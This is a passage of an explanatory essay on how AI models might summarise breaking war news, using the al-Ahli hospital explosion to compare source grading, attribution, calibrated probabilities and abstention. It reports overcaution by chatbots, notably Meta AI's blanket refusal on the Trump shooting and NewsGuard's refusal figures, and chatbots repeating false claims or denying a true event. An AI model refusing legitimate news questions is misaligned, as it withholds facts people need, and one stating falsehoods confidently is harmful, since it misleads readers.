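- *Weak*: only one source makes the claim, though it may include victims' details or images.
- *Contested*: there are competing claims about who was responsible.
- *Discounted*: researchers can show that the dead were combatants or that another party was probably responsible, or they conclude that no civilians were likely harmed.

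"Confirmed" therefore means that an army has admitted killing civilians. The army is an interested party, and nobody independent need have checked its claim. The admission is still very strong evidence, since armies seldom admit to deaths they did not cause. But a model that repeats the grade should write "the army has accepted responsibility" and not just "confirmed", which readers will take to mean that someone investigated.

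In Gaza, researchers also record who carried out a strike separately from whether it harmed civilians. According to Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), a strike is "declared" if a party accepts responsibility, "likely" if at least two sources explicitly name the same party, and a "single source claim" if only one does. An incident can therefore be "fair" on the deaths and a "single source claim" on who caused them. Summaries should also separate the two, because deaths are often confirmed long before there is evidence of who was responsible.

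The note also allows an inference to count toward the grades. Local sources in Gaza rarely name Israeli forces, and Airwars found that these sources assume Israel is responsible because the bombardment is so intense. One source that names a belligerent is therefore enough for a "fair" grade there. This adjustment is sensible, but a summary that left out the explanation would present an assumption as something sources had reported.

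Airwars grades al-Ahli as "contested". Its researchers concentrated on identifying the dead and did not analyse the cause in depth. They found at least 63 known civilians killed, including as many as 27 children, and used the ministry's 471 as the upper limit. Airwars wrote that most investigations had concluded that a Palestinian group's rocket was the likely cause, though without definitive proof. The grade alone would suggest two equally supported accounts, but Airwars corrects that impression by reporting what other investigations concluded, without making its own estimate.

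"Contested" can also mean that nobody has been blamed. Airwars' *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026) applies the word to strikes on ships for which no source names an attacker, and lists Iran, Israel and the United States as possible attackers. A model should say whether the parties accuse each other or nobody has accused anyone.

### The UN's verified deaths

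The UN human rights office, OHCHR, has a stricter rule for its casualty counts. It includes a death only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the death happened as described. OHCHR (2023) defines this standard as a body of verified information that would persuade an ordinarily prudent observer. Under OHCHR guidance for organizations that supply data, information generally counts as verified when other reliable sources corroborate it.

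The UN's *Guidance on Casualty Recording* starts with where a claim came from. Investigators ask how each source learned of the incident and why they are reporting it, then work out whether the sources know about it independently. They also check whether the account makes sense and fits other known facts. Victims, eyewitnesses and post-mortem reports are primary sources. Relatives who were not present, news stories and reports by campaign groups are secondary, as is nearly everything a chatbot retrieves in the first hours after an incident.

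Dawn reported that the UN required at least three separate sources for each death it counted in Gaza, such as neighbours, family members and hospital records. Deaths with less support stay out of the count until someone corroborates them, so the count excludes claims that have been reported but not confirmed.

This makes the UN's figure a minimum, which is easy to misuse in a summary. *Nearly 70 per cent of Gaza war dead are women and children*, published by The Independent in November 2024, gives 8,119 deaths verified by the UN and more than 43,000 reported by Palestinian health authorities. The UN figure covered the first seven months of the war and the other covered thirteen, and a death the UN has not verified may only lack a third source. The gap therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of the reported deaths were doubtful, as a model might conclude. Dawn noted that the UN had repeatedly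 called the health authorities' figures reliable.

Subtracting one update from the next to count the deaths in between is also a mistake. OHCHR warned in its June 2023 figures for Ukraine that the increase did not represent the deaths of the previous twelve days, because it included earlier deaths that investigators had since corroborated and left out some recent ones they were still checking.

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) shows how to present confirmed and reported figures together. The mission counted 1,396 civilians killed in Ukraine in those six months. It cited the Russian authorities for a figure of 250 civilian deaths inside Russia, and did not add the two together. In *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), it counted "at least" 372 civilians killed in October. A model summarizing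 that figure should keep the "at least".

| Scheme | Confirmed | Reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO code | Credibility 1, if the sources are independent | Credibility 2 to 6 | No grade |
| Directive 206 | No label, but the source description can show it | No label, but the source description can show it | Judgments carry references to their sources |
| Airwars | No exact equivalent; "confirmed" means that a belligerent accepts responsibility | Fair, weak or contested | Assumed responsibility can lie behind a "fair" grade in Gaza |
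| UN human rights office | Included in the count | Left out until corroborated | No separate category |

### Five outlets and one ministry

All four schemes depend on recognizing when two reports come from the same source. At 9:50 p.m. on the night of the explosion, the *Times* and AP were both reporting that Israel had struck the hospital, both citing the health ministry. Someone who counted them as two sources could have called the strike "likely" under Airwars' definition, while someone who traced them to their *origin*, the body that first made the claim, would have called it a "single source claim". The UN calls this problem circular reporting.

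A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether reports share a source. Suppose the odds of a claim being true are 1 to 1 before any reports arrive, and a source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three, so five of them raise the odds to 243 to 1. If five outlets are repeating one ministry, only the ministry's statement counts, and the odds are 3 to 1.

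| What five matching reports rest on | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent origins | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Two independent origins | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One origin | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One origin that would probably say it anyway | 1.125 to 1 | 53% |

The last row is the most realistic for an accusation in a war. If a ministry would blame the enemy 90% of the time when the enemy was responsible and 80% of the time when it was not, its accusation multiplies the odds that the enemy was responsible by only 90/80, or 1.125. A denial is weak evidence for the same reason. An admission is strong evidence because a guilty party is far more likely to make one than an innocent party.

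These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones for a particular ministry. People who hold the second view would leave them out and have the model group its pages by original source and write "five outlets, all citing the health ministry".

One side's claims can also be repeated more often for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The Forward pointed out that Israel had several official accounts on X that generally echoed each other, while most social media platforms banned Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Meanwhile, the governments of Egypt and Iran and the US congresswoman Rashida Tlaib all stated as fact that Israel had hit the hospital. If they were relying on the ministry, their statements added no evidence.

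Sources that work independently can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Several analysts studied the Al Jazeera video independently, but if the projectile in it had nothing to do with the hospital, their agreement about it was no evidence of the cause. A model therefore has to check what evidence each source used as well as who published first.

### Software that traces claims and assesses outlets

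Researchers have built tools for parts of this work. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) linked each sentence of a summary to the source sentences most likely to support it, then asked analysts whether those sentences did support it. They compared summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote from whole documents with summaries it wrote by paraphrasing key sentences that a program had extracted. The second kind was easier to trace to its sources, but only 58.9% of its sentences were fully supported when the sources were tweets, Reddit posts and news snippets about disasters, compared with at least 74% for newswire stories and cybersecurity reports.

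GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The gap between the datasets is more relevant, because early material about a war is more like the disaster posts than like finished news stories. Even a perfect link shows only that the summary matches its source, and the source may be wrong.

Other tools assess the outlet. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested models on writing background checks for 200 news sources, covering topics such as ownership, funding, political leaning and past errors. The results were compared with checks by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, a US organization. Every model reproduced less than 30% of the reference facts, and about 5% to 11% of the facts conflicted. Giving the models a library of web documents helped only slightly. The low score is partly due to selection, since a model can write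 a sound profile that mentions different facts. The errors are more worrying, because a false statement about who owns an outlet could lead readers to dismiss accurate reporting.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that checks each claim in a summary against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. Two models from different companies vote on whether the evidence contradicts the claim, and a third makes small corrections. This made the summaries more factually consistent. But on the first night of a crisis, all three places may contain the same statement from a ministry, and the system would count the repetition as agreement. It needs a step that traces the evidence to its origin.

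### Does attribution create false balance?

Critics of this approach object that "Israel says one thing and Hamas says another" makes every dispute look evenly balanced and leaves readers to settle it with less knowledge than the model has. The *Times* homepage came close to this at 11:28 p.m. Gaza time, when its secondary headline was "Israeli and Gazan Officials Blame Each Other for Explosion". The headline was accurate but didn't help readers decide whom to believe.

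The objection holds for bare attribution but is much weaker against summaries that also report what has been checked. In the BBC's *Gaza hospital*, the BBC Verify team reported that it had matched the buildings in the footage to satellite images but could not verify the phone call Israel said it had intercepted. It noticed that an Israeli spokesman had named a nearby cemetery as the launch site while showing a map that put the site further away. It also approached 20 organizations with weapons expertise and spoke to experts at six of them, three of whom said the blast was not consistent with a typical Israeli air strike using a large munition.

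A reader of that article can see which account the evidence favored and how thin the evidence was, although the BBC put no probability on either account. The summary "Experts doubt that it was an Israeli air strike" would have left out that most of the experts approached had not replied or would not comment, and that the doubt concerned one type of strike.

A model can attribute claims to their sources without treating them all equally. If independent checks contradict a claim, the model should say so directly, and once a fact is confirmed, the model should stop presenting it as one side's allegation. For example, "Palestinian officials say there was an explosion at the hospital" would have been misleading a day later, because NPR had verified the videos by then.

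This approach still has drawbacks. The model can pass on other people's judgments about the cause, but in the first hours there may be none worth passing on. A reader who asks what probably happened will then get no answer, even if the model could have made a reasonable guess. Choosing which sources to include and which to put first also involves judgments that the reader cannot see.

### Al-Ahli at three hours, by attribution

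At 9:50 p.m. Gaza time, a model following the second view might have answered:

> Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry says an Israeli air strike hit al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City this evening, but nobody independent has confirmed this. Israel's military says it is checking and has neither accepted nor denied responsibility. Officials in Gaza have given different death tolls, and there is no independent count. The ministry's figure was at least 200 at 8:36 p.m. and is now at least 500, while a civil defence chief has said 300. The New York Times and the Associated Press are carrying the ministry's account, but they cite the ministry, so their reports do not confirm it. No independent investigator has published findings from the site. Munition fragments or clear pictures of the point of impact could help show what caused the explosion.

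Unlike the answer in the first view's style, this one has no estimate of Israeli responsibility or forecast of the death toll. It also leaves out the possibility of a misfired Palestinian rocket, because no source in the search results had yet raised it. That omission is hard to defend, since rockets had fallen short in Gaza before and a well-informed reader would have thought of it. A less strict version could mention the earlier misfires, cite whoever had documented them, and say that nobody had yet linked them to this explosion.

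Soon afterwards, Israel's military blamed Islamic Jihad, citing "intelligence from multiple sources" (Deccan Herald, 2023). The military had not published that intelligence, so a revised summary should attribute the whole claim to the military and count it as one source.

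## The third view: the model states its own calibrated confidence

Under the third view, a model asked who hit a hospital should give an answer and an honest probability that the answer is right. It would attach a probability to each important claim, and its developers would train it until the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the claims proved true. The first view also allows percentages but mainly regulates wording, so an analyst can follow the US directive exactly and still be wrong about half of the claims he or she calls "very likely".

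The case for stated probabilities starts with the fact that people act on what they read. An aid agency may have to decide tonight whether to send a convoy past the hospital, and if the summary only lists who has accused whom, the staff must guess the odds. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about a doctor who reads an AI-written case report. If the report puts condition A at 60% and mentions B and C as possibilities, the doctor can weigh the treatments. A report that confidently names the wrong condition leads to the wrong treatment, and one that names no condition gives the doctor nothing to weigh.

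A summary without probabilities still contains judgments. When a model leads with the ministry's accusation and puts Israel's reply further down, readers will draw some conclusion about who is probably right, and nobody can check whether the model's developers would stand behind that conclusion. If the model instead states a figure such as 70%, readers can challenge it, and developers can record it with thousands of others and see how often the 70% claims came true.

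### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to be honest about uncertainty, but OpenAI discourages the percentages that this view calls for. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, states that Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Claude should also follow the evidence even where it conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. This matters a great deal in a war, because official bodies are often parties to the dispute.

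Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and calls this "epistemic cowardice". But it wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people at once. The constitution doesn't settle how these two principles apply to a disputed air strike. Anthropic says it might write more specific guidelines, including advice on weighing search results of differing reliability. For breaking news, that advice would probably matter more than either principle.

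OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the equivalent document for its own models, is more detailed. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By default, though, the model should express doubt in conversational language and "avoid quantifying its uncertainty" unless a user or developer asks for numbers. That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits but no change to this advice.

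One phrase OpenAI suggests is "If my sources are correct". This is a fair warning, but on the first night of a crisis the reader mostly wants to know how likely the sources are to be correct. The Spec has a more useful example, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another and neither company has explained. The good answer gives the reason that reports suggest, adds another possible reason, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states a reason as fact or only calls everything speculation.

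### Getting a confidence estimate from a model

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and then picking one. Developers can use these probabilities directly by asking the model whether an Israeli strike caused the explosion, allowing only "yes" or "no", and reading off the probability of "yes". This works for short answers but not for paragraphs. A sentence that blames Israel can be worded in hundreds of ways, and the probability of any one wording reveals little about the model's confidence in the claim.

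Token probabilities can also be badly calibrated. Band and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to have this problem on multiple-choice questions. A simple rescaling that makes the probabilities less extreme fixes it.

Asking the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure" is easier, and it works with any chatbot and any kind of claim. But the model produces the figure in the same way as the rest of its text, so "90%" may reflect how people usually write about the topic more than the model's chance of being right. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 publications since 2022 on models' stated confidence. They found that most relied on prompting a model for a number, which they consider inadequate.

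A developer can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. The answers vary because the model chooses each token partly at random. If fourteen of twenty answers blame an Israeli strike, the model's estimated confidence in that explanation is 70%. This method is fairly well calibrated for short factual questions, but it takes twenty times as much computation as a single answer.

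### Training a model to word its confidence

Band and colleagues used this counting method to train models to write whole paragraphs with suitable confidence statements. They began with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and a set of trivia questions with known answers.

The researchers first had the small model write many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merged these into one paragraph, wording each claim according to how often it had appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J as the answer and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph would reflect that split. They then trained the small model to write paragraphs like the merged ones in a single attempt.

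Next, the researchers rewarded the model for its effect on readers. A reader saw a paragraph the model had written, then a related question, and gave a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, so a paragraph that left the reader almost certain of a wrong answer earned a much lower reward than one that left the reader 50% sure of the right one. Hiring people to read every paragraph would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained two other models to do it. One extracted the possible answers from a paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability.

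"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" defines a model as *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts. Calibration is therefore measured on readers' forecasts, so if a writer means 80% by "probably" and readers take it to mean 60%, the 60% is scored.

The new model led readers, both human and simulated, to make much better calibrated forecasts than a version of the same model trained only to be correct, and it was at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions that were not part of its training. Its calibration was comparable to GPT-4's although it got far more facts wrong, so a model can have relatively little knowledge and still convey its uncertainty accurately. It also used a wide range of confidence levels. This matters because a model that is right 60% of the time could achieve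 perfect calibration by attaching "60%" to every claim, but readers couldn't use those numbers to tell its good claims from its bad ones.

The trained model can still hedge between wrong answers. Its biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and described his birthplace as uncertain, either Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so a reader who trusted the hedge would have ruled out the right answer. A summary of the al-Ahli explosion that split its confidence between an Israeli bomb and a Palestinian rocket could mislead readers in the same way if the cause was something else.

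Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about wars. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, which few people reading about Gaza could do. The calibrated models also tended to make claims that were true but less precise. A claim like "There was an explosion in Gaza City" is very likely to be true, but someone who has seen the headlines learns nothing from it.

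### How well models' words match their accuracy

A model's confidence statements can be checked against its internal uncertainty or against the correct answers. If a model blames Israel in twelve of twenty attempts and a rocket in the other eight, but states each answer as plain fact, it fails the first check because its wording hides uncertainty that the developer can measure. A model that confidently repeats the same false claim in all twenty attempts passes the first check but fails the second.

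The available numbers mostly come from the second kind of check. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. A model with an error that large might state 90% confidence in answers that are right 46% of the time. They also tested words that strengthen or weaken a claim, such as "certainly" and "might". The results ranged from cases where these words tracked correctness perfectly to cases where the models sounded surer when they were wrong. Results varied widely with the subject and the context of the conversation, so good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good calibration on a war.

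Ulmer and colleagues also cite a test that the Columbia Journalism Review ran in March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify the news article that an excerpt came from. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Both sets of figures are evidence that a model can write fluently without hedging well. They don't measure the chatbots people use at the end of 2026, because newer models have replaced all the ones tested.

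### Models against human forecasters

The best recent evidence for this view comes from forecasting contests, in which models assign probabilities to future events. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten of its professional forecasters. In the table, a score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

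| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, shows that the summer contest was nearly a tie. Two equally good teams would differ by at least as much about 94% of the time. The top four individual forecasters were still human. But in September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, for the first time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, changed his mind in *Tetlock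 Among the Machines* (2026). He has been working with an AI forecasting company, so he is not a neutral judge.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, covers wars more directly. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. According to Epoch AI, one of these databases is ACLED, which records armed conflict around the world. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had earlier expected this around November.

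The announcement is open to two serious objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the second objection rests on something the institute itself had acknowledged. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* states that the institute's original human sample and the latest models had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

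The other objection is that the models' probabilities may depend on market prices. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August and found that none reliably beat the price it had been given. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the problem isn't specific to AI. But there is usually no market price in the first hours after an explosion, and a model that does well by staying close to one hasn't shown that it can forecast well without it.

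The overall scores also mix conflict with finance, economics and other subjects, so they don't measure how well models forecast wars in particular. Still, models can now produce useful probabilities about world events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) put general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems that win contests, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. He thinks the open problem is how far this success will carry over to less conventional questions.

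Unlike a question in a forecasting contest, "Who hit al-Ahli?" has no written rules for deciding the answer and no date on which someone will apply them. More than three years after the explosion, there is still no agreed answer to score a model against.

### When all the retrieved pages could be wrong

Suppose a model retrieves ten pages on the first evening, all of which trace back to Gaza's health ministry, and writes twenty answers from them. All twenty may blame an Israeli strike. The counting method would then put the model's confidence at 100%, but the agreement only measures how consistently the model reads those ten pages. Another thousand answers would add no evidence about the explosion. Using different models is of limited help, because they would retrieve much the same pages. A bigger crowd doesn't always improve forecasts either. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots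 scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten.

Token probabilities and stated percentages have the same weakness, and attribution makes it worse. A model can be 99% sure that "the ministry says an Israeli strike hit the hospital" because that statement is in its source. If the summary drops the attribution but keeps the confidence, the reader gets "an Israeli strike hit the hospital (99%)", a number that the ministry's statement doesn't support. A model that gives probabilities must therefore make clear whether each one refers to what a source said or to what happened.

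Training on trivia won't fix this, because it taught Band and colleagues' model how far to trust its own memory of settled facts. To learn how far to trust a warring party's first statement, a model would need many early claims from past conflicts, paired with what investigators later established. Developers could collect these, but today's models were trained on text that reveals how those conflicts turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, cautions against trusting claims that models beat superforecasters on questions with known answers, because information about the outcome so often leaks in. Li and colleagues, cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), found that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably work either. Developers would have to record the model's probabilities during new conflicts and wait for investigators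 to establish what happened.

A model also has to change its estimate when better evidence arrives. Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a benchmark called EvolveCast. According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, they found that models usually changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently. In a war, such a model would keep its estimate too close to the first evening's reports after the evidence had changed.

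### Base rates and a source's record

Proponents can accept all of this and still defend giving a number. A model with no independent evidence about one explosion has learned a lot about earlier ones. It can use the *base rate*, meaning how often each cause was behind similar events, and each source's past accuracy. Experienced war correspondents do the same, usually without telling their audience.

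How much this helps depends on the base rate. Suppose, for illustration, that Israeli munitions caused 80% of deadly explosions in Gaza during Israeli bombing campaigns. The odds of an Israeli strike then start at 4 to 1. With the multiplier of 1.125 from the second view, the ministry's accusation raises them only to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If the base rate were 95%, the same accusation would raise the probability to 96%.

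The model's answer therefore comes almost entirely from the base rate, which depends on which events it treats as similar. Israeli strikes must have caused the great majority of explosions in Gaza that week, but explosions that reportedly killed hundreds of people in a hospital compound have very few precedents. A misfired rocket was also a real possibility, as the one in Jabalya in 2021 had shown. Two careful analysts could have started at 60% and 90%, and the evidence available that evening would not have brought their estimates much closer.

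A source's record has similar limits. The Gaza health authorities' reputation for reliable casualty counts is only a weak reason to trust a figure that more than doubled in under an hour, and it has no bearing on whose munition exploded.

I think the proponents' reply succeeds in showing that a model can have a reasonable estimate without independent evidence.

A model that uses a base rate should name it, so that readers who think it picked the wrong comparison can adjust the estimate. Round numbers also help, because people generally take "70%" as approximate and "68%" as a measurement.

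### Al-Ahli at three hours, with stated probabilities

An answer in this style, given at 9:50 p.m. Gaza time on 17 October 2023, might have read as follows. The percentages are illustrative, because no current model can answer without being influenced by what it has learned about the aftermath.

> An explosion hit al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City this evening (about 97% likely). Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blames an Israeli air strike, and Israel's military says it is checking. The cause was either an Israeli strike (about 70% likely), a Palestinian rocket that fell short (about 20%), or something else (about 10%). These estimates rest mainly on how common each cause has been in Gaza, especially during the past ten days of Israeli bombing. The ministry's accusation changes them only slightly, and news reports that repeat it don't change them further. The ministry's death toll has risen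 from at least 200 to at least 500 in under an hour, while a civil defence chief has said 300. There is about an 85% chance that more than 100 people died and about a 30% chance that at least 500 did. No independent investigator has published findings from the site. Clear pictures of the impact point could greatly raise or lower the 70% estimate.

This answer gives the aid agency more information than the attributed version, including the possibility of a misfired rocket. It also leans towards Israeli responsibility, although much of the evidence from the following weeks pointed the other way. The 70% could still have been a good estimate, because a calibrated model is wrong about three in ten of its 70% claims. But a reader who saw only this answer would have gone on believing that Israel was probably responsible.

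Developers could score only one of the six probabilities today, the 97%, because the cause and the death toll are still in dispute. If other conflicts are similar, most of a model's track record will come from claims that nobody disputed for long. A good record on those claims is weak evidence that readers can trust its 70% on a disputed strike.

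## The fourth view: say little until the facts settle

All three sample answers about al-Ahli repeat unverified death tolls, and two of them estimate who was to blame. People who hold the fourth view would cut nearly all of that. When an event is only hours old, they want the model to decline to answer, or to state the little that is known and send the reader to live reporting. Machine-learning researchers call withholding an answer or a judgment *abstention*. The view comes less from written doctrine than from technology companies that switched something off after it went wrong, and from publishers and fact-checkers who distrust chatbots on breaking news.

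### Why waiting might help

The best reason to wait is that the same model will probably answer better tomorrow, because it will have better pages to retrieve. NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. In its report for June 2025, when Israel and Iran were at war, NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots struggled when accurate reporting was scarce or arrived later than the false claims. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, questioned Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its fact checks and again afterwards. Several wrong answers became right once the fact check was online, though others stayed wrong.

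Most readers also lose little by waiting. Someone in Leeds or Chicago is rarely worse off for learning tomorrow, rather than tonight, who hit a hospital. A false answer is harder to undo. The *New York Times* could attach an editors' note to its al-Ahli coverage, but a chatbot doesn't usually go back to the people it misinformed, and many of them will never ask again. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, however well hedged, so by that ranking silence is better whenever a wrong answer is likely enough.

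### Meta AI and the Trump shooting

After a gunman shot at Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, Meta programmed its assistant to reply to questions about the attack with a generic statement that it couldn't provide any information. Kaplan (2024) explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the first reports were full of confusion and conspiracy theories, including claims that nobody had tried to kill Trump, and that Meta preferred giving no answer to giving a false one. Zelly Martin, a researcher quoted by Širovnik in the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts, pointed to *data voids*, topics on which there is so little reliable information that false material spreads easily.

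The block did not work well. Meta AI still answered in a small number of cases, sometimes asserting that the shooting had not happened. Users complained that the assistant was withholding information, and on 30 July Trump urged supporters to "go after Meta and Google", PolitiFact reported. By then the basic facts had been clear for two weeks. Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, conceded that the company should have updated the replies sooner. A company that blocks a topic needs to decide at the start when the block will end, or who will lift it.

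### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024 a new iPhone feature used AI to condense notifications from news apps. It sent some BBC readers a false alert that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Willison (2024) noted that a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu also became "Netanyahu arrested". The alerts appeared to come from the news organizations.

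The BBC complained in December, and in January Apple promised to make the role of AI clearer. When critics said this fell short, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Reporters Without Borders wanted them to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No newsroom could meet that standard either. The Star's *AI chatbots unable to accurately summarise news, BBC study finds* (2025) quotes Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, who called the suspension "bold and responsible" and asked other technology companies to listen to publishers too.

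Apple's pause supports the fourth view less than it seems to, because the errors had nothing to do with unsettled facts. The *Times* headline accurately reported a warrant, but the software turned it into an arrest, which would have been just as wrong a month later. The pause was still sensible because readers lost almost nothing. They could read the publisher's own headline instead, whereas someone a chatbot refuses to answer may have no alternative.

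The summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, this time in italics and labeled as AI-written (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). Users who turned them on saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information" (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). Apple then released the feature to the public. Instead of withholding the summaries, it now relied on users to check them.

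### NewsGuard's two Augusts

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports figures that support the fourth view. In August 2024, ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, declined to answer 31% of prompts and repeated a false claim in 18% of responses. A year later, they declined none and repeated false claims in 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots gained web search and stopped declining prompts, but began to treat unreliable pages as credible.

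For NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts test ten chatbots on ten claims from the company's catalogue of provably false claims, covering politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands. They choose claims that are spreading in the month of the test. Each chatbot gets every claim in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. That makes 30 prompts per chatbot and 300 in total. Only a third of the prompts are neutral, so the results probably overstate how often an ordinary question gets a false answer.

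NewsGuard sells AI companies ratings and data that they can use to tune their models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need help. It has no obvious interest in making refusal look good. It also counts refusals as failures, and it acknowledges in a press release (NewsGuard, 2025) that the failure rate measured this way fell from 49% to 35% over the year.

The doubling also depends on which months are compared. The table adds results from NewsGuard's first audit (*AI Misinformation Monitor*), the June 2025 report, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes refusals.

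| Month | Chatbots | Repeated the false claim | Declined | Refuted it | False share of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

From one July to the next, false answers fell by a third and refusals nearly disappeared. Each audit used only ten claims, so two or three unusually convincing ones could change the rate of false answers substantially.

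Even the August figures don't show whether the cautious chatbots served people better. Between August 2024 and August 2025, refusals fell by 31 points, while false answers rose by 17 and correct answers by 14. If a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a false answer −*h*, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18*h* and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35*h*. The scores are equal when *h* is 14/17, or about 0.82. So if a false answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good, the 2024 chatbots score higher. On the July figures, the 2025 chatbots score higher whatever the value of *h*.

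A bigger problem with applying any of this to a war is that every claim in the audit is false, so a chatbot that denied every surprising story would get a perfect score. ChatGPT denied a true one in January 2026, telling a *Wired* journalist "That didn't happen" hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The audit also counts "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a failure. That is fair when a claim has already been disproved, but on the first evening at al-Ahli, that response would have been a good answer to who was responsible.

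### What refusal costs

A person with family near the hospital may need to know right away which roads are open, whether there is an evacuation order, or where ambulances are taking the wounded. Reports about these things can also be wrong, and acting on a wrong one can be dangerous, so a model should give the source and time of each report and point to the emergency services. But a block on the whole topic would withhold this urgent safety information along with claims about who was responsible.

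People who get no answer will look elsewhere, and they may find something worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines in its test. The test doesn't show where people go after a refusal. Linking to a good page with live updates would also remove much of the risk.

A blanket refusal also withholds undisputed facts. Meta AI's users could not get confirmation that someone had shot at Trump. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, lists "Refusal to answer legitimate news questions" among the ways assistants fail. It recommends that assistants convey the level of certainty that the evidence warrants. The BBC had welcomed Apple's pause nine months earlier because the software had distorted its headlines, which is consistent with objecting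 to assistants that refuse fair questions.

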